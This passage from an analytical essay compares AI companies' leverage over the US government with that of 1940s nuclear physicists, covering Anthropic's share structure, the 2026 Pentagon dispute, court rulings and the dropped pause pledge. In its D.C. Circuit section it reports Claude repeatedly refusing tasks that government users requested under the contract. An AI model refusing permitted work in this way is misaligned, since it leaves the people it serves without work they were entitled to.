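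| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| F | A company formed by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
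| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

Anthropic's governance is unusual because it includes a trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an insider's account by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who were the company's outside lawyers, describes the trust as a group of experts in AI and ethics who gain power over the board with time. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. They cannot directly dismiss its chief executive, Dario Amodei, but they can replace the directors who could, as NDTV Profit explains in *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

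Anthropic says its public-benefit status gives its board legal latitude to weigh harm to outsiders in decisions such as whether to deploy a system. Directors may put safety ahead of profit but are not required to, so much still depends on who they are.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have the strongest position. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and the share keeps 50.1 per cent of the general vote however many ordinary shares the company issues. Several of the seven are researchers, including Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who both trained as theoretical physicists. These two have a kind of power that Szilard never had, but they have it because they founded the company, and someone who joined in 2024 and did equally good research does not have it.

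Other employees get Class E shares. By Zvi's reading, they receive votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, and together with the founders they can overrule the trust. This is more power than the Army offered the staff of the Metallurgical Laboratory. But on this account, the employees' votes matter most when they side with the founders against the trustees, they have little means of opposing the founders, and their Class E shares expire when the Class F share does.

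Anthropic will split its board into three groups serving staggered three-year terms once most of the founders have left and the Class F share has lapsed, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). This makes a quick takeover of the board harder and should help the company's stated purpose survive a change of executives. Nobody yet knows how the arrangement will work when the trust, the founders and investors disagree. Anthropic's shares came to market only within weeks of the October filing, according to Zvi's *AI #195*.

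### OpenAI and Meta

The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI's commercial company and can remove them. After a restructuring in October 2025, the Foundation held about 26 per cent of the shares and Microsoft about 27 per cent. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the restructuring on conditions, including that the Foundation keep a safety committee with authority to halt a model's release. Neither state owned any part of OpenAI, but they could bargain over who would control it because its origin as a charity gave them legal grounds to object.

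These terms may not last. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement should its structure get in the way of selling shares to the public. The same article covers a paper that rates Anthropic's design above OpenAI's but does not claim that it resolves the conflict between mission and money.

OpenAI also provides the clearest case of employees overruling a board. In November 2023 the directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to resign and follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. The staff could not vote to reinstate him, but they had an employer ready to take nearly all of them at once, and they agreed with one another, unlike the Chicago scientists of 1945. They won Altman's return but no standing right to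 a say in the company's decisions, and a threat like that is hard to repeat over a smaller question.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, holds a majority of the votes through a special class of shares, and the company has no foundation or trust above it. Fewer people can therefore stop him from committing the company to a policy, or reversing one, than can stop the chief executives of Anthropic or OpenAI.

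Private ownership therefore helps some AI builders much more than others. Companies gain the most, because they still own the model after a customer has used it. Executives gain where the voting rules protect them. Nobody in 1945 had a comparable position, since the president could dismiss even Bush and Conant. Researchers, the physicists' nearest counterparts, gain money and a choice of employers but do not own what they make.

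### Could the state take over?

The government could try to take control of AI as it did with nuclear energy in 1946, but it would need Congress to pass a law. When Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so without a law authorizing it. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) put the combined value of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, at close to $4 trillion in June 2026. That is more than half of annual federal spending and over a hundred times the cost of the Manhattan Project.

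The price of buying the companies gives them some protection, but a government that only wants control does not have to buy them. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled them for all its customers to be sure of complying. The department later lifted the restrictions and Anthropic restored the models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). But blocking sales is easier than making a company do work it objects to.

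### The Defense Production Act

The main law for that purpose is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 after the Korean War began, and which the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic in February 2026. It gives the president these powers:

- He can require a company to accept an order that he considers necessary for national defence and to fill it ahead of other customers' orders. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities.
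- He can use loans, purchases and other payments to expand the production of things the country is short of.
- He can demand information from companies about their operations.

Wilfully refusing a priority order is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The original Act also let the government requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. Under the remaining powers, the government can require a company to fill its orders first, but it can't take the company's property. Most of the Act expires unless Congress periodically renews it.

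In 2023 President Joe Biden issued an executive order that used the information power to make developers of the largest AI models report on their training and safety tests. President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. It is less clear whether the power over orders covers the models themselves, and no court had ruled on that when the Pentagon made its threat.

The argument that it does starts from the Act's broad wording. The Act covers services and technical information as well as goods, and lets the president place an order with anyone he finds capable of performing it. An AI company that sells access to a model is selling a service. An order to put the Pentagon ahead of other customers looks much like the priority orders it routinely places with other suppliers.

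A company might have grounds to refuse a government order for its model. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may turn down a priority order for an item it does not supply, or from a buyer that will not accept its regular terms of sale. If a company has trained a model to refuse certain tasks, a version without the refusals would arguably be a new product that it does not supply. The company could also argue that forcing it to retrain a model amounts to compelled speech.

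The government's best reply is that many limits on use are only contract clauses, which can be deleted without changing the model. A company that has waived its terms for some customers will also struggle to argue that they are its regular terms. So the Defense Production Act probably gives the state a fairly good claim to a model as it stands, and a much weaker one to a model that the company would have to make specially. The best-known recent precedent doesn't settle this. In 2020 Trump invoked the Act to make General Motors produce ventilators, which it had never sold, but the company was already preparing to make them and did not fight the order.

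The Act's power to compel contracts also excludes employment contracts, so the president could order Anthropic to supply a model but could not use the same power to order a researcher to work on it. If the order required retraining the model, the researchers who knew how to do it could resign. Employees rarely have a freedom that their employer lacks, though this one would matter little if other staff were willing to do the work.

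### Proposals for public ownership

By mid-2026, public stakes in AI companies had support on both the American left and right. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50 per cent tax on certain companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, with votes and board seats, and pay dividends to citizens. Dolan notes in *Automatic for the people?* that Trump called a public stake "very interesting" and that officials had held preliminary talks with companies about giving up shares voluntarily. The administration had already taken 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, and that stake had grown in value from $10 billion to $50 billion.

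Ackerman (2026) argues for full nationalization in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, on the grounds that AI is a weapon of mass destruction, which a society cannot leave in the hands of oligarchs. Congress reasoned in much the same way about fissile material in 1946. The argument is strongest for models that could help almost anyone do enormous harm, but it is weak for the many uses of AI that threaten nobody. It also assumes that the state would be a more careful owner, yet the government that the Franck committee complained about in 1945 already owned the atomic bomb.

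Sanders's argument for public shares in AI companies is partly about money and partly about control. He argues that the public should share in the profits because it paid for much of the underlying research and will bear many of the costs if AI displaces workers. Ordinary taxes could achieve that, but they would not give the public a vote on what the companies build, so control is the better reason for wanting shares.

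Some executives half-expect to lose control of their companies to the government. Altman has said it might be better if building artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most tasks, "were a government project", though he did not think this likely on the current path. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* also reports a warning from Alex Karp, head of the defence software company Palantir, that an industry which takes away white-collar jobs and refuses to help the military is inviting nationalisation. If he is right, a company becomes more likely to be nationalised each time it uses its right to refuse military work.

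Opponents of government control dispute the need for it as well as the method. Adam Thierer argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution produces the same demand for central management or state ownership. That pattern is a good reason for suspicion, but the demand prevailed for nuclear weapons, and few people now want to reverse that. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) accuses Trump's supporters of hypocrisy for embracing government stakes that they would have called socialism under a Democrat, but this criticism of the advocates doesn't address whether the stakes are good policy.

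The practical objections are more persuasive. Dolan lists the risks that state ownership would deter private capital, politicise decisions about AI and leave taxpayers with losses. A government that owned half a company would also profit from the sales it was supposed to regulate. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict after 1954, when it had to both promote nuclear power and police its safety. Congress broke it up in 1974 largely for that reason.

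Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, prefers that the government take small, non-voting stakes in companies that benefit from public computing, contracts or energy. He thinks these stakes would make the industry more legitimate in the public's eyes, and he cites reports that OpenAI discussed giving the government 5 per cent. He also believes nationalisation has already begun, because he counts subsidies, procurement and export controls as forms of it. That definition is too broad to be useful here, because it would make most defence contractors state companies. A non-voting 5 per cent stake would leave the executives in charge and give the government a financial reason to keep the company valuable, which might well strengthen the company's position.

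Even a 50 per cent stake would not automatically give the state control. If the state held half of Anthropic's Class A shares after the sale to the public, it would have about a quarter of the general vote, because the founders' single share carries more votes than all the others combined. The trust would also still choose most of the board. To gain control, Congress would have to override the company's charter as well as take the shares. The change would matter less to researchers, who would be employees either way.

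### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

By the autumn of 2026, the Trump administration had chosen a milder approach. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). They agreed to maintain internal controls, hire outside auditors and make a board committee responsible for the risks. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, and AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) describes it as a commitment by the companies to police themselves.

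Five days later, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its head is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, a lawyer who previously ran the country's financial markets regulator. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. It is a task force and will not operate as a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* It has received no models, data centres or shares to own.

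The Force has 120 days from the announcement, until 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what role the government should have in overseeing it. In mid-October, Clayton said the group was considering a duty on developers to report incidents. According to MeriTalk (2026), his example was 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's AI agents had submitted through a State Department website during testing. He wanted the public to see the government as "the cop on the beat", which would mean turning some of the accord's promises into requirements.

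The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November to coordinate prosecutions and lawsuits involving AI and act as the department's main contact with Clayton's group. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a law firm's note from later that month, could not yet identify any practical effect.

These arrangements give companies more access than they give researchers. Executives signed the accord. Trump's list of groups the Force would consult includes AI companies, consumers and religious organisations, but not the people who do the technical work. In 1945, by contrast, the Interim Committee had a panel of four physicists.

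Under the arrangements, every company also keeps its models, its revenue and its right to sue. It is less certain how long companies will keep the right to refuse. According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), the Force will recommend better ways for the government to respond to AI failures, including under authorities it already has. Officials have already used one such authority, export controls, to take two models out of service.

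## One state customer and many commercial customers

A monopsony is a market with a single buyer. That buyer can pay less than competing buyers would, or insist on conditions that a seller with other customers would reject. The usual textbook example is a town with one mine, where a miner who quarrels with the manager has to move away or learn another trade.

The US government had an unusually strict monopsony on American nuclear weapons work. Once the Atomic Energy Commission owned all the fissile material, no company could lawfully build a bomb for anyone else, and a physicist who offered his knowledge to another country risked prison or execution. Physicists who fell out with the government could still earn a living. Szilard moved into biology after the war, and Oppenheimer stayed on as director of the Institute for Advanced Study after he lost his clearance. But nobody else could hire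 them to work on weapons, so when they left, the government lost only their labour and no rival gained it.

Teller was a partial exception. He left Los Alamos in 1951, unhappy with its work on the hydrogen bomb, and campaigned for a second weapons laboratory. The Air Force backed him, and the Commission opened one at Livermore, California, the next year. Different branches of a government can evidently compete for the same expert. But Teller was offering more weapons, and a physicist who wanted fewer had no comparable backer.

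### Who buys from AI companies

AI companies sell to businesses, consumers and foreign customers as well as to governments. OpenAI gets much of its income from individual ChatGPT subscribers, while Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which pay by usage. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. They included over half of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, and over 30 per cent of the Global 2000, a list of large companies worldwide. No customer provided more than 10 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, although the five largest together provided about a quarter.

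The annual figures below come from Financial Express, the second-quarter figure from Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, and the third-quarter figure from Zvi. The first-quarter figure is the first-half total minus the second-quarter figure.

| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Scaled up to a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | n/a |
| 2024 | $386 million | n/a |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | n/a |
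| January to March 2026 | about $4.7 billion | about $19 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $11.56 billion | about $46 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $16.8 billion | about $67 billion |

AI companies usually advertise their sales as a run rate, which is current revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic put its own at $14 billion in February 2026, three times its 2025 revenue. Run rates deserve some suspicion because no auditor checks them, each company can choose its own method, and they assume that customers will keep buying at the same pace. Anthropic's later accounts support its claim, since revenue for the whole first quarter was equivalent to about $19 billion a year. The latest run rate is less secure as a forecast, because customers can cut their spending by making less use of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, and growth slowed to 45 per cent in the third quarter. Anthropic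 left the run rate blank in the October version of its prospectus.

On these figures, Anthropic's five largest customers paid it an average of about $1.7 billion each in nine months, while its contract with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years. Anthropic refused the Pentagon in February 2026, and this difference in revenue makes the case a good test of whether commercial customers allow a company to refuse a state.

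### What the Pentagon wanted

Judge Rita Lin heard one of the two resulting lawsuits in San Francisco, and her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed the $200 million agreement in July 2025. Anthropic's terms for this work were looser than its commercial terms and permitted analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human decision.

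In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow Claude to be used "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that AI made surveillance possible on a scale that existing law did not address, so a lawful use could still be dangerous. He also argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Better models could remove that objection, but they would make the surveillance problem worse.

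The Pentagon held that Congress and the courts decide what the military may do, and that a supplier should not add rules. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, also had a practical complaint. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, defended the Pentagon on similar grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), arguing that a vendor the military depends on creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses.

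That is a serious argument for buying from somebody else. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Lin later agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose one. The two sides went to court because the government did much more than end the contract.

### The directives of 27 February 2026

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors and none would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which bars a supplier from specified government work on security grounds, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Officials would have treated Anthropic as either too dangerous to use or too important to do without.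 On 26 February, Amodei said publicly that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but he gave the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it up to six months. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk and that no business working with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", even activity unrelated to defence.

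Hegseth formally made the designation on 3 March under two separate laws. Michael was still negotiating. He emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice, to say the two sides were "very close here".

Both sides had made it hard for themselves to back down. Amodei had publicly cited his conscience, and Hegseth had called his decision final. Michael's email suggests that little disagreement over the contract remained, and that these public positions made it harder to settle.

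### Judge Lin's ruling of 27 August

Anthropic sued in San Francisco on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Lin granted an injunction that suspended the directives and the designation before her while the case continued. She did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic. On 27 August she ruled for the company on nearly every claim and called the government's measures "illegal and baseless".

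Her reasoning had four main parts:

- **Retaliation:** Officials punished Anthropic for criticising the government in public, which violated the First Amendment. Michael's own memorandum named the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for raising its risk level.
- **Notice:** The government violated the Fifth Amendment by blacklisting Anthropic without first giving it a chance to respond.
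- **The statute:** The law in her case, Section 3252 of Title 10, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin held that it was aimed at covert attacks, and openly insisting on contract terms is not one.
- **Evidence:** Michael had claimed that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic showed that it could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government did not dispute this in court.

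Lin also thought the government's conduct showed it did not really fear sabotage. It had threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude, had kept negotiating after the designation, and was discussing how to use a newer Anthropic model, Mythos. The government conceded that Hegseth had no authority to forbid all commercial dealings with the company. Anthropic lost outright only on its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. According to MeriTalk, Lin also ruled against final orders by eight agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, to stop using Anthropic's products.

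### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September

The other designation relied on Section 4713 of Title 41, part of a 2018 law on supply-chain security. Anthropic challenged it in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, a panel refused in April to suspend it because the judges considered "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company less serious than having courts manage military procurement during a war.

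The same three judges upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 law did not require a hostile motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes their view that the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a future version would refuse work the contract allowed.

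The majority also relied on past friction, including Claude's repeated refusals of tasks that government users requested and a dispute over whether the contract covered an operation overseas (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's critical account, objects that Anthropic later resolved the refusals. In one case that Lin described, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, so the refusals are fairly weak evidence about the version built for national security work. The majority's main argument, about training, does not depend on them.

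Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Her vote is hard to attribute to party, since Republican presidents nominated all three judges. She was also on the panel that refused to suspend the designation in April, so she had not been hostile to the government's case throughout.

### How both rulings can stand

Both rulings can stand because they concern different orders under different statutes. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the D.C. Circuit distinguished Lin's reasoning about the word "adversary" and did not reject it.

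| | Lin, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Unconstitutional | A harmless error, because a hearing would not have changed the decision |
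| Result | A permanent injunction against the designation and related orders | The designation remains in force |

The courts defined a risk differently because the statutes differ, but that doesn't explain why they also disagreed about the facts. Hegseth made both designations on the same day and on the same record, yet Lin concluded that he was punishing speech and the D.C. Circuit concluded that he was not. This may be partly because Lin also considered the angry public statements and the ban on all commercial dealings, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower order that applied only to the Pentagon's own supply chain and is easier to justify as an ordinary procurement decision.

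Under the two rulings, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work, but other agencies may still use it. Government lawyers told Lin's court that the directives would not stop defence contractors from using Claude for other customers, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, citing Henderson's dissent. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor, excused Hegseth from the law's notice requirements, departed from the court's own due process precedents, and ignored plain evidence of retaliation. The first argument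 matters to other AI companies too. They all train their models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading of the law, the Pentagon could probably exclude any of them.

On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would rehear the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed its panels' rulings in favour of the executive. Three cases are a small basis for a prediction, but they show that the court sometimes corrects its panels in such disputes.

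### What the refusal cost

The Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million over two years. Spread evenly, that would have been $100 million a year, or about 0.7 per cent of Anthropic's $14 billion annual revenue run rate that February.

The government's response threatened far more than that. Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that if the full restrictions stood, it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with worries about the designation. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

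Anthropic prepared those estimates for a lawsuit, so it had a reason to make them large. The government replied that the company's revenue had kept growing. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had been blocking most of the measures since March. Her objection is sound, so nobody knows what the full boycott would have done. But the D.C. Circuit never suspended the Pentagon's narrower exclusion, and Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first quarter and the third. The company could evidently withstand losing the Pentagon and its contractors' military work, though it might not have survived the ban that Hegseth originally announced.

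Investors were not put off either. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, the most any company had raised in a public share sale. The next day, Michael said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the shares were already sliding towards their offer price that morning, but new shares often swing widely, and the timing doesn't show that Michael caused the fall.

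A physicist who refused weapons work in 1950 could leave for a university job, whereas Anthropic could refuse and keep selling the same product to thousands of other customers. It also had enough money to take the government to court twice. Commercial customers gave the company much more independence than the physicists had, at least while the courts stopped the government from scaring those customers away.

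### OpenAI and Google as replacements

A refusal changes what a state does only if the state cannot get the same thing elsewhere. Hegseth's remark about other vendors was accurate. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the directives. By June, Michael said the department had moved about two-thirds of its Anthropic-based systems to competitors, and he later said it was installing OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini across classified networks with little disruption, according to MeriTalk.

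The "any lawful use" clause was by then Pentagon policy for every AI contract. OpenAI accepted the clause but said it had still secured limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, which it based largely on existing law and enforced partly through its own safety systems. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater", which, if he is right, means the limits prohibit almost nothing that was not already illegal. If OpenAI is right, a company could get some protection by accepting the Pentagon's principle and negotiating the details quietly.

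The Pentagon still had a supplier after Anthropic refused, though none of this shows that it has used a competitor's model for mass surveillance or autonomous killing. The refusal would have had more effect if OpenAI and Google had joined it, but each stood to gain customers by staying out, and competitors who agree to refuse a buyer may face antitrust complaints.

Anthropic also had little control over the models it had already supplied. Its limits on military use existed only in the contract. The company could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to block it. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the war with Iran even after the negotiations collapsed. Amodei had said before the directives that Anthropic never objected to particular military operations, so this use did not necessarily breach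 the limits. But it shows that a state can keep using a supplier's product while in open conflict with the supplier.

Lin's ruling limited the government's power to punish a supplier for speaking, and the Pentagon gave up defending its ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic. Both outcomes help companies that want to refuse, but neither changed any rule about surveillance or autonomous weapons.

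Researchers had a smaller part in this than the company and its chief executive. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin's court that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about AI's risks. Their brief helped Lin find that the measures were likely to silence people, but it put no pressure on the Pentagon. A researcher who opposed autonomous weapons had her employer's support at Anthropic, but at a company that accepted the Pentagon's terms she would have had to persuade her managers or leave.

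### Why officials still wanted Mythos

Mythos is unusually good at finding and fixing weaknesses in software. Anthropic announced it in April 2026, six weeks after Trump wrote that the government would never do business with the company again. Anthropic limited early use to defensive cybersecurity. It briefed several agencies before the announcement and later gave government partners access. It also committed resources to securing critical software, at no cost to national security customers. On 17 April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos. News reports from around that time, cited in Lin's ruling, said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it.

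Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because of what it could do with software vulnerabilities, and that the whole government was handling it. The Pentagon could replace Claude for general work because OpenAI and Google sold something similar. For a time, officials had no equally good substitute for Mythos, and they were willing to overlook the dispute to get it. Like Teller, Anthropic found that one part of the government wanted what another part was trying to exclude.

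This episode is the best evidence that an AI company can have leverage over a state, and the leverage came from having a better model than its rivals, not from commercial income. Anthropic apparently did not make access to Mythos conditional on the two limits or on an end to the designation, so nobody knows what it could have obtained. Trying would have been risky, because withholding a tool that protects critical software would have seemed to confirm Michael's warnings about the company. This kind of leverage also lasts only until a competitor has a model nearly as good.

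### Cloud suppliers, investors and competitors

A company with many customers depends on the market as a whole. Anthropic buys much of the enormous computing power it needs from competitors. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that it has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, by 2029. Once all of that capacity is available, the bill will be about $3.1 billion a month, more than half of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* notes that some of its other computing commitments are conditional and may cost less than their headline totals.

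Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings was dangerous to Anthropic because the company cannot train or run its models without Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell computing services to the Pentagon. Taken literally, the ban would have forced these suppliers to choose between Anthropic and the military. The threat failed because Hegseth had no legal authority to carry it out, but Congress could give a later secretary that authority.

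Investors have less direct control. Dissatisfied shareholders cannot outvote Anthropic's founders, but they can sell their shares, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise money and leaves its employees poorer. Anthropic is better protected from this than most rivals. It had large reserves even before the share sale, and Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that it made a small operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 while OpenAI's losses grew. Zvi nevertheless thinks the prospectus plays down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety, as one might expect in a document written for prospective investors.

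Competitors constrain Anthropic most. According to Zvi, the company told investors it would lose to its rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to develop better AI. He also concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow its frontier model development on its own and wants any slowdown to apply to the whole industry.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic had already made that choice in the same week as its confrontation with the Pentagon. Since 2023 its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety rules, had committed it to pause the development of more dangerous models if adequate safeguards were not ready. A new version that took effect on 24 February 2026 removed that commitment. Anthropic now says it would consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It does not promise to stop if it has no significant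 lead.

Anthropic argued that a pause by one developer would not make the world safer if others carried on. It said the least careful developers would then set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. It also said that governments had not introduced the regulation it had hoped for, and that some of the strongest safeguards were impractical for a single company. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *Time* magazine that commitments binding only Anthropic no longer made sense while competitors raced ahead. In place of the pledge, the company promised to publish safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

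Critics replied that the pledge was supposed to withstand competitive pressure. A promise that lapses when rivals catch up protects no one when protection is most needed. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, saw merit in the new reports but worried that without firm thresholds the danger could grow gradually and never trigger an alarm. The change also weakens Anthropic's other promises somewhat, because governments and competitors have now seen the company abandon a commitment that had become a competitive disadvantage.

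Anthropic's argument has some merit, because if its rivals had kept going, it might have lost its position by pausing and achieved little. But every leading developer can reason the same way, and if they all do, none will stop first. Still, competition has not made every delay impossible, since Anthropic delayed training one powerful model later in 2026 over security concerns.

Anthropic's two decisions that February carried very different financial risks. Refusing the Pentagon put less than 1 per cent of annual revenue at risk, before the government retaliated, and left the rest of the business free to grow. An open-ended pause would have threatened nearly all of the company's income, because customers who pay by use can switch to a better model. Commercial success therefore made it easier for Anthropic's executives to turn down one powerful customer and harder for them to stop developing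 models. The physicists did not face that commercial pressure. When the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers opposed a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb in 1949, they had no shareholders to satisfy or market share to lose, but they also could not make the government follow their advice.

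## A finished weapon and a product that is continually replaced

The government could ignore its scientific advisers in 1949 partly because the Manhattan Project had already produced a working weapon. By the end of 1945 the United States had two bomb designs that had worked in combat, plants that made more uranium and plutonium, and written records of how to repeat the work. A physicist who quit in 1943 might have delayed the bomb, but when one quit in 1946, the government kept the designs, plants and records. In the Nash example, delivery of the weapon cut the state's loss if negotiations failed from 42.5 points to 2.5.

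### Los Alamos after the war

Many of the builders did quit. Oppenheimer resigned as director of Los Alamos in October 1945. Hans Bethe, head of the theoretical division, returned to Cornell University, and Fermi went to Chicago. The soldiers who did much of the technical work went home as the Army discharged them. Within about a year, the staff fell from more than 3,000 to somewhat over 1,000. Nobody knew whether Congress would keep the laboratory open. When the water pipeline froze that winter, the Army had to truck water in.

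Teller tried to bargain. When the new director, Norris Bradbury, asked him to lead the theoretical division, Teller said he would stay only if the laboratory worked hard on a hydrogen bomb or tested about a dozen atomic bombs a year. Bradbury could promise neither, so Teller left for Chicago early in 1946 and Bradbury gave the post to someone else.

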